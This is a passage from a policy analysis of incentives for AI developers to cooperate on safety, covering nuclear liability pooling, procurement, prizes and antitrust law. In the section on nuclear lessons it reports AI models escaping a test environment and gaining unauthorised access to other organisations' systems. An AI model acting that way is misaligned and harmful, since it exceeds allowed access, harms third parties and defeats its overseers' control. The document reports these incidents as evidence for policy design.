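### How American nuclear operators share losses

American nuclear operators have shared losses by law since the 1970s. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 capped the damages a nuclear company would have to pay after an accident. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover at first, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's contribution with a charge on the whole industry.

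The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how an accident is paid for today:

- Private insurance at the site covers the first $500 million of harm to the public.
- All large reactors in the country share the damage above that equally, whoever caused it. Each can be charged up to about $158 million per accident.
- A surcharge of up to 5% can raise the limit to $165.9 million per reactor.

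With 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing above that amount, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays $500 million, and the other $2.5 billion is split equally across 95 reactors, at $26.3 million each. A company with 20 reactors would owe $526 million for an accident at another company's plant. It could spread the payment over two years, because eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) limits the charge to $24,714,000 per reactor per accident in any one year.

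Each operator must prove every year that it could pay, for instance with a bond, a letter of credit or evidence of enough cash flow. If an operator fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's safety regulator, can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence.

No accident has triggered the shared charge. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, well within the $140 million of private insurance then available. The Act shows that a government can get competitors to promise money to each other's victims, but how they would behave if they had to pay is still unknown.

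The equal split also weakens each operator's reason to be careful. A company with one reactor pays only one ninety-fifth of the damage above $500 million, even if the accident is its fault. It would still lose its plant, which is a strong incentive. Critics also call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident at three reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

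### The industry's own inspectors

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators followed a presidential panel's recommendation and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts. The members oversee INPO, but they also gave it the authority to press any of them to change, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

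INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced people from other companies, who watch the staff at work and look for weaknesses. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but at a yearly industry meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a bad grade there is embarrassing.

A bad grade can also cost an operator money. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for cleaning up after an accident, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides it. NEIL, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, though the size of the discount is not public. According to a Captive International report on NEIL's credit rating, the insurer can also charge its members up to ten times their annual premium after heavy losses, so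 every operator has a financial stake in how well the others maintain their plants.

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Price–Anderson created INPO by making the plants each other's insurers. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because in 1979 the shared charge could cost at most $5 million per reactor. A second accident could have cost the operators far more by turning the public against every plant in the country, which is the explanation Joseph Rees gave in his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

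Safety and reliability improved over the following decades. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by the 2000s it did so less than once a year. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s.

It is hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules at the same time, and companies that ran many plants took over from companies that ran one. In a 2014 study, Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, after utilities sold reactors to companies in competitive electricity markets. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO official gives the utilities most of the credit and names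 several other bodies that helped. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

Askell and colleagues thought INPO's link with a regulator was a likely reason for its success, and events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania support them. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding operators asleep on duty. The company's leaders left only after the shutdown and another harsh report from INPO.

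*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. Some new companies also plan to build reactors below 100 megawatts, which are not subject to the shared charge, so their owners would have less money at stake in each other's safety.

### Shared liability in the two-firm game

Making AI developers share losses equally could speed up a race. Suppose a disaster in the two-firm game also does 300 of damage to the public, and each firm has set aside enough money to pay. As before, each firm that goes Fast adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster and gains 22 before any liability.

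| Who pays for the damage | Expected cost to a firm of going Fast | Expected cost to its rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | Fast |
| The firm that caused it | 30 | 0 | Careful |
| Both firms equally | 15 | 15 | Fast |
| The firm that caused it pays the first 200, and both share the rest | 25 | 5 | Careful |

Under an equal split, each firm pays only half the cost of its own haste, so both race. The split also gives each firm a reason to spend up to 15 on making its rival careful, but that helps only if the firm can influence its rival. Under the last rule, the firm that caused the damage pays most of the cost, and the other still has a reason to help. Price–Anderson has a similar order of payment, but an insurer pays the first layer, so a plant's owner bears that layer mainly through premiums, which average about $1.5 million a year per site.

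### Proposals for AI developers

Ordinary insurers have been wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks and had considered setting money aside in its own insurer. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard insurance policies, introduced optional wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but only because the Price–Anderson Act covers them.

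In two papers from 2024, Cristian Trout made the most direct attempt to apply the nuclear model to AI. In the first, he proposed making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for catastrophes their models cause, and requiring them to insure against this liability. Strict liability means that victims do not have to prove negligence. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on prevention, as nuclear insurers do. In July 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, made a similar case in the essay *Underwriting Superintelligence*, arguing that insurers would develop standards and audits because they lose money when AI fails.

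Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz doubted this in a 2025 paper on the lessons of cyber insurance. They argued that insurers had done little to improve cybersecurity, partly because they lacked good data on which precautions worked. That is a serious objection to relying on ordinary insurers for AI, where the data are even scarcer. It applies less to a mutual insurer owned by developers, whose engineers could inspect and understand each other's systems.

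### What carries over from nuclear power

A pool of AI developers would have very few members. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion. But each developer would have much more reason to check on its rivals, because it would pay a fifth of the shared damage from a rival's accident, instead of about 1% as in the nuclear industry.

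The members would also compete more closely than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most nuclear utilities had a regional monopoly, so an engineer could help another plant without their own employer losing customers. An inspector from a rival AI company could learn things worth billions. Inspectors who worked for the insurer could reduce this problem, although they might know less about the newest systems. A pool that shared its members' prices or decided who could enter the market would raise questions of competition law.

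The lack of a loss history is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Insurers had no record of serious reactor accidents in 1957, but the government made cover possible by limiting liability and taking on most of the risk beyond what private insurers covered. There are also already AI incidents to learn from. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Developers who had to pay for each other's accidents would want to hear about such incidents quickly.

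The hardest problem is losses that exceed any developer's assets, because they give even a profit-minded company too little reason for caution. Sharing the losses among five companies helps only up to the total that all five can pay. Requiring guarantees in advance, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, would make companies more likely to pay what they promised, but it wouldn't make those sums large enough. A disaster that ruined the whole industry would leave no company able to pay, and no payment could compensate for one that killed a large part of humanity.

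Trout's second paper tries to solve this by charging developers before anything goes wrong. The government would require developers to buy insurance from it against losses too large for private insurers, and would set each developer's fee according to how dangerous its work appeared. It would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and paying them in a way designed to reward honest answers. Trout would spend the fees on safety research that the developers chose together. A careful developer would pay less even if no disaster ever happened, so its incentive would not depend on surviving one. But experts disagree so widely about the danger that one reasonable panel's estimates could lead to a fee many times higher than another's.

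## Public purchasing, purchase guarantees and prizes

A government can pay for safety work directly, without having to put a price on danger. As a customer, it can favour developers that share their findings. It can also promise money for a result that nobody has produced yet.

### Contracts that favour sharing

Suppose an agency counts a bid as 10% lower if the developer shares its safety findings with rivals. Developer A shares its findings and bids $100 million, while B keeps its findings secret and bids $95 million. The agency compares $90 million with $95 million, chooses A and pays the full $100 million, which is $5 million more than B bid. If B had bid $85 million, B would have won anyway. The preference therefore matters most to developers that expect a close contest.

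A stricter rule would allow bids only from developers that share their findings. This would strengthen the incentive to share, but if only one developer qualifies, it can charge a very high price.

The agency could also accept only joint bids from rivals. Like the joint bonus in the two-firm game, such a contract gives little incentive to a firm that doubts its rival will cooperate. It also leaves the agency with fewer offers, because four developers that pair up submit two bids. If the agency instead gives preference to bidders that share, a developer can qualify without finding a partner.

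US federal agencies already attach conditions to the AI they buy. Under an executive order of July 2025, the language models they buy must meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order does not call for developers to share safety findings.

### How much leverage federal purchases give

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if Anthropic received the full amount in a single year, it would be less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, which Anthropic said in April 2026 had passed a rate of $30 billion. Other agencies also buy AI, but in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them its chatbot for $1. This suggests that developers want government customers for more than the immediate revenue.

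A $200 million contract with a 20% profit margin would earn the developer $40 million in profit. That would easily pay for writing up and releasing a safety method, but not for a three-month delay to a major product.

A dispute with the government can cost a developer much more than the contract is worth. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Arbel cites the dispute to show how much federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. But the department was using its leverage to try to loosen Anthropic's restrictions, so more government purchasing power would not necessarily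 make AI safer.

### A contest that few teams enter

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend public purchasing combined with a tax on AI. They model the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every team that takes part pays for its own research but only one can win. A team's chance of winning is

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ / (*b*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the team's research, *x*ⱼ is its rival's, *a*ᵢ is the highest chance of winning that the team's technology allows, and *b*ᵢ measures how hard the research is. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of research costs *c*ᵢ. Teams want the best possible chance of winning, but they will not take part if they expect to lose money.

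A team with no active rival keeps adding research until it expects only to break even, which happens at *a*/*c* − *b* units. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 10 and *c* is 0.01. The team then does 40 − 10 = 30 units of research. This gives it a 30% chance of winning and costs 0.3, which equals its expected winnings.

A weaker team with an *a* of 0.3 would have a coefficient of 20. If the stronger team does 30 units of research, the weaker team's first unit would bring in about 0.0075 and cost 0.01, so it would not take part. Only the team with the highest coefficient takes part, unless several are tied.

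Naudé and Dimitri conclude that there will never be many serious competitors, and suggest no more than about half a dozen. Taken literally, their model predicts only one competitor, which does not fit a race between several well-funded developers.

The result also depends on what the stronger team wants. If it maximizes its profit instead of its chance of winning, it does less research and leaves room for the weaker team. In the example, the stronger team does 7.5 units of research and the weaker team does 12.5. Two teams now compete instead of one, but total research falls from 30 units to 20, and the chance that either reaches AGI falls from 30% to 22.5%. In this model, having fewer teams can increase the chance of reaching the dangerous goal.

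### Second prizes and taxes

A team that misses AGI may still build something valuable. Suppose a lesser system is worth a quarter of the main prize, and the team's highest chance of ending up with only that system is 40%. This raises the team's research from 30 units to 40. Its chance of reaching AGI rises from 30% to 32%, and it has another 32% chance of building the lesser system. (Naudé and Dimitri's formula would put the chance of AGI at 40%, because it counts the value of the second prize as extra probability. The direction of the effect is the same.)

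They argue that an intermediate prize raises both the quality of research and the chance that somebody reaches AGI. Only the second claim follows from the model, which has no measure of quality or safety. A team could spend all the extra money on working faster.

A tax on the winner has the opposite effect. At 50%, the stronger team cuts its research from 30 units to 10, and its chance of reaching AGI falls to 20%. At 75%, it gives up. Unlike the flat profits tax in the two-firm game, this tax changes behaviour, because it takes part of the prize without lowering the cost of research.

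Naudé and Dimitri would set the tax rate according to how friendly the AGI turned out to be, up to 100% for the most dangerous kind. But the teams in their model cannot choose a friendlier design, so the tax can only make them do less research. A government would also struggle to collect it after a catastrophe.

They present public purchasing as a practical way to offer the intermediate prize. The government would buy advanced systems short of AGI, write safety constraints into the contracts and coordinate the developers. One example they give is the EU's innovation partnership, in which a public buyer and selected firms agree to develop a new product together.

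The second prize and the tax work against each other. In the example, a 25% tax on AGI exactly cancels the second prize, and the team goes back to 30 units of research and a 30% chance. Combining them makes sense if the government buys only safe systems and taxes only dangerous ones, which is close to what Naudé and Dimitri recommend. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from their model, which does not distinguish safe from dangerous research. The teams in the model also cannot cooperate, so it cannot show that purchasing would coordinate them.

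### Arbel's charter, licences and medal

Besides the tax credits described earlier, Arbel's April 2026 article proposes an AI Safety Charter. Developers that demonstrated "safety leadership" would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. A developer could qualify without helping a rival, so the charter would encourage collaboration only if it required members to share their findings.

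Arbel also wants developers to license patented safety inventions to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, at modest royalties. If a method cost $20 million to develop and four rivals paid $6 million each, the inventor would make $4 million and all five developers could use it. But an inventor may never learn that a rival is using its method inside a private training run. For methods that developers already publish free of charge, royalties would also be worse than the current practice. Arbel's model of good conduct is Volvo, which in 1959 let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without charge.

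The third proposal is a Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal for perhaps three organisations a year. The medal would reward sharing, because recipients would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. A public leaderboard would also track which developers solved recognised safety problems first. Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake, but acknowledges that many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capabilities. A developer might therefore climb the leaderboard simply by building more capable AI.

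### What the awards for quality and workplace safety achieved

Arbel's main evidence for awards is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 and which carries no cash prize. Arbel cites an estimate that the award's benefits were 820 times its costs.

That figure comes from Link and Scott's *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (2011). The programme asked 273 recent applicants to complete a survey, and 45 did. These respondents estimated how much it would have cost to reach the same standard without the award's published criteria, how much they would still have lost in earnings, and how much their customers would still have lost. Link and Scott then scaled these estimates to all 273 applicants according to their sales.

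The ratio is 3 to 1 if only the avoided costs are counted. The rest of the 820-to-1 ratio comes from two hypothetical questions, which respondents answered by choosing a percentage of their total revenue. An organisation with revenue of $1 billion that chose the lowest option above zero was claiming a loss of $50 million to $100 million a year. The organisations had also chosen to apply for the award, and those that found it most useful may have been more likely to answer.

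Even if the ratio were right, it would be weak evidence about the value of prestige, because Link and Scott were valuing a public guide to good management and the feedback applicants received. They note that many firms use the guide without ever applying for the award. The study is therefore better evidence for publishing a good safety standard than for giving an award.

Arbel's other example is the Voluntary Protection Programs, through which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognises workplaces with good safety systems. Arbel notes that these workplaces have injury rates about half the industry average. But GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) explains that a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join. OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme, so nobody knew whether membership reduced injuries. OSHA did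 commission a study, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and GAO judged the results unreliable.

The programme also kept members that no longer met its standards. In 2007, 12% of the sites had an average injury rate above that of their industry. GAO found that, of 30 sites where workers had died between 2003 and 2008, OSHA had let 17 stay until their next scheduled review, including one that had had three fatal accidents. A later audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found similar problems at 13% of participants, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*.

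Members were exempt from routine inspections, a reward similar to the simpler compliance that Arbel's charter would offer. This exemption reduced the scrutiny that might have exposed a bad member.

Some employees told GAO that managers used the injury-rate requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries. An AI award for low incident counts could likewise encourage developers to hide failures that their rivals need to know about. A better award would go to developers that disclose failures and explain how they fixed them.

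### The guaranteed market for pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price once it exists. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

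According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much it promised to supply of the expected need, 200 million doses a year. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. They received the money as a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, on top of the normal price, for roughly the first fifth of the doses.

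By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting the pneumococcal vaccine, and by one estimate the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. Kremer and his co-authors, who had helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

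The commitment seems to have increased production more than research. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of new vaccines, and two suitable ones were already far along when it began. There were also vaccine shortages in the first three or four years.

Critics thought the companies were paid too much. The MSF Access Campaign (2020) argues that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs, and that prices fell by only about 15% in a decade. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is worse, because children go without the vaccine if companies refuse. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if companies were even 4% likely to refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less.

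The scheme did not make the companies collaborate. GSK and Pfizer each supplied its own vaccine under separate contracts, and neither earned more by helping the other. They did not compete hard on price either, partly because a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, did not qualify until 2019.

### The American purchase of COVID-19 vaccines

The United States combined purchase guarantees with direct funding for COVID-19 vaccines. By March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to developing, making and distributing them, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*. It supported six candidates using three technologies, so that one failure would not end the programme.

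The terms differed between companies. *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection* reports that in July 2020 the government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. TIME reported that the purchase depended on approval and that neither Pfizer nor its German partner BioNTech took American money for development. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for research and a supply contract worth up to $1.5 billion.

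Pfizer's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States less than five months after the order. Two others had it by the end of February 2021, but the remaining three still did not in January 2022. The guarantees let companies build up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Their effect on the speed of research is less clear, because any company with a successful vaccine could expect enormous demand anyway.

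Some rivals did work together. After abandoning a vaccine candidate of its own in January 2021, Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine. Helping was easier because Merck no longer had a competing vaccine to protect. Pfizer and BioNTech had teamed up before the American order, as had Sanofi and GSK, so the purchases did not create those partnerships.

The government did most of the coordinating itself. According to GAO, its teams met each company daily in the autumn of 2020 to identify risks and shortages. Officials could therefore notice a problem common to several companies without the companies having to talk to each other. Officials who bought AI from several developers could do the same with safety failures, if their contracts let them pass on what they learned.

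A government contract paid Moderna for its vaccine without requiring the company to share the knowledge behind it. Moderna promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic but refused to share its technology with a South African centre that was trying to make similar vaccines, according to *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*. An AI developer could likewise sell the government a safe system and keep its safety methods secret.

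### Prizes and funds for AI safety research

Existing funds for shared AI safety research are small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors in 2023, with just over $10 million for independent researchers. Britain's Alignment Project had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The £27 million is less than a fifth of the maximum value of one of the Defense Department's contracts. Through both funds, rival companies pay for research that all of them can use, but neither fund requires the companies to share what their own safety teams discover.

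The largest recent prize contest in a related field was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The contest offered $29.5 million, including $4 million for the winner, and finalists had to release their systems as open source. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contestants but did not compete for the prize. A prize of a few million dollars can attract universities and small companies, but would hardly influence a frontier developer's plans.

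A larger prize or purchase guarantee for AI safety would need a clear definition of success. Vaccine buyers could rely on clinical trials, but no comparable trial shows that a method reliably detects deception in an AI model. A developer could meet the written specification with something useless in practice. Kremer and colleagues discuss the same danger for vaccines that are far from completion. They propose that recipient countries pay part of the price, since countries will not pay for a vaccine they do not want.

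An AI safety prize could use rival developers in the same way. The government might pay $20 million when a developer publishes a new safety test, and another $20 million for each of the first four rivals that adopt it. The developer would then earn most of the money by making its test easy for rivals to use. A rival might refuse to adopt a good test to deny the developer its payment, so the government would have to pay the rival something too. It would also need auditors to check that the rivals were using the test.

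## Competition law as a cost of cooperating

Rival developers have to discuss their products before they can share safety tests or agree on standards. In the United States, such talks can lead to a lawsuit. The federal government, the states and customers can sue companies that agree not to compete, and customers who win collect three times their losses. This risk adds to the expected cost of cooperating.

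### How the threat of a lawsuit works like a tax

The expected legal cost of an agreement is roughly the chance of losing in court multiplied by the damages, plus the lawyers' fees. Suppose a joint safety project would save a developer $30 million, but its lawyers see a 2% chance that customers will prove $500 million of harm. Tripling raises the damages to $1.5 billion, so the expected damages are $30 million. Legal fees of $5 million bring the total to $35 million, which is more than the project saves. If customers could recover only their actual losses, the total would be $15 million and the project would be worthwhile.

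The risk can be even greater for a developer with cautious or poorer partners. An American court can make any one party to an unlawful agreement pay all the damages, and that company has no right to recover a share from the others.

In the two-firm game, the legal cost lowers only *a*, because a firm that is careful on its own has made no agreement. With a bonus of 25 for joint caution, two Careful firms earn 75 each, and either would get 72 by switching to Fast, so an expected legal cost above 3 cancels the bonus's effect. Without the bonus, both firms would race even if the legal cost were zero. Relief from competition law can therefore keep another incentive working, but it is usually not enough by itself. The exception is the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms would slow down if they could believe each other's promises, so permission to make those promises might be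 enough.

The cost of cooperating under competition law has no published rate, unlike a tax, so each company's lawyers have to guess it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that the prospect of years in court deters developers even from cooperating in ways that a judge might eventually allow. Developers would also face follow-on suits from customers, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

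### What developers may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

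| Form of collaboration | Likely treatment in the United States | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Judged by its effects | Talk of prices, release dates or product plans |
| Joint safety research | Judged by its effects | Limits on the partners' other research |
| Common safety standards | Judged by their effects | A standard that shuts out a smaller rival |
| Each developer pauses by its own decision | Lawful, since there is no agreement | Private assurances between rivals |
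| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Uncertain | One developer's failed test stops another's work |
| Developers agree with each other to pause | Possibly illegal in itself | Firm commitments and penalties |

The last three rows follow Felstead, who compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the danger was under control.

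A purely voluntary version carries little legal risk, but each developer may doubt that the others will stop. Commitments, notices, verification and penalties would reassure them, but as Felstead points out, the same features would help a plaintiff prove that the rivals had agreed to limit output.

### Why safety is a weak defence in court

The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes it doubtful that a court would accept an agreement between developers on the ground that it prevented a catastrophe. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

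The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant must show that an agreement helps competition and cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. It did not find that the engineers were wrong about safety. Developers could argue that a shared safety test helps competition because it helps customers compare products. That argument is much harder to make for a slowdown, which makes customers wait longer for better products and protects many people who are not customers. Harm to outsiders is the main economic reason for developers to cooperate, but it does little to help them defend an agreement in court.

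Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But few company lawyers would want to be the first to test that argument when losing could mean triple damages.

### The National Cooperative Research Act

Congress has reduced the legal risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research ventures by their effects on competition. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the work they described can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. The government publishes the notice, which names the partners and describes the venture's aims.

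A 1993 amendment extended the Act to joint production. In 2004 Congress extended it to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. A standards body for AI safety could therefore limit its own liability to actual damages while its members still faced triple damages.

More than 900 research ventures, including SEMATECH, had registered under the Act by the end of 2003, according to the National Science Foundation. Registrations peaked in the mid-1990s. The total is weak evidence that the Act created partnerships, because registering is cheap and companies may register ventures they would have started anyway.

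AI developers could use the Act for safety research, since it covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, registered in 2020 and has since released a safety benchmark.

The Act would not protect an agreement to slow AI development. It excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. Developers could study deception in AI models together under the Act, but could not agree to limit their separate capability research. The Act also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs and sales, unless the research requires them.

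### Research agreements in Europe

Under a 2023 EU regulation, a research agreement that meets certain conditions is lawful without any notice to the authorities. If the partners compete with each other, their combined share of the relevant markets must not exceed 25%. All partners must have access to the final results, and the agreement cannot stop them from doing research in unrelated fields.

Two leading AI developers might together have more than 25% of the market, depending on whether it is defined as chatbots, AI models or business software in general. A larger share would not make their agreement illegal, but they would have to assess for themselves whether its benefits justified the harm to competition. The American Act has no limit on market share, so it is more useful to the largest developers, although it leaves them liable for actual damages.

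EU claimants can recover only their actual losses, but the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Their technical meetings also had legitimate purposes, so AI developers that discuss safety standards could run a similar risk if they agree not to exceed a minimum standard.

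The EU's competition chief said in September 2026 that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is plausible if customers value safety and can recognise it, but less so for dangers that customers cannot see or that fall on others.

### The exemption bill of July 2026

Members of Congress were drafting an exemption for AI months before the developers' September calls for a slowdown. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have protected companies that exchanged information about serious AI security risks. On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a similar amendment to the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Record, the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which left it pending without a vote.

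Ten days later, the two senators joined Latta and Representative George Whitesides in introducing a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could share information, staff, software or other help to deal with a covered risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice.

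The July 13 amendment had protected exchanges of information about a coordinated delay. The bill also protected the agreement itself. The covered risks include theft by hostile states, help with biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers.

The protection has strict conditions. In court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. This could be difficult if slowing down also saved the developer money or protected its lead. A company that received safety information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for other purposes.

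The bill would reduce expected damages more than it would reduce legal fees, because a developer might still have to defend its motives at trial. In the earlier example, if the bill cut the chance of losing from 2% to 0.5%, expected damages would fall from $30 million to $7.5 million, but the developer might still pay the $5 million in legal fees.

Supervision of a slowdown would be light. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but not wait for approval, and the department could not make the notice public. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, market-sharing or boycotts. That clause does not mention agreements to delay, so the main safeguard for these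 is the requirement that safety be their only real purpose.

The sponsors presented the bill chiefly as a defence against China. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, emphasises distillation, in which a foreign developer trains its own model on the outputs of an American one. The listed supporters include Google and several AI safety groups, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The sponsors modelled the bill on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That law is a good precedent for the first part of the bill, but it does not let competitors delay their products together.

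*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. The exemption was still a proposal when the developers made their own case for legal protection that month.

### The request for a waiver and the lawsuit

In his essay of September 12, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would need to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported his proposals the same day, though Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption.

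Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed, largely on September 12, to slow development, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

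The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also considers AI dangerous. He warned that it "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law has long protected competitors that lobby the government together, so developers face much less legal risk if they jointly ask for a compulsory slowdown than if they agree among themselves to slow down.

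The plaintiffs' hardest task is to prove that an agreement existed. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and courts require more evidence than similar behaviour. The plaintiffs would also have to show that development slowed and that subscribers lost something as a result.

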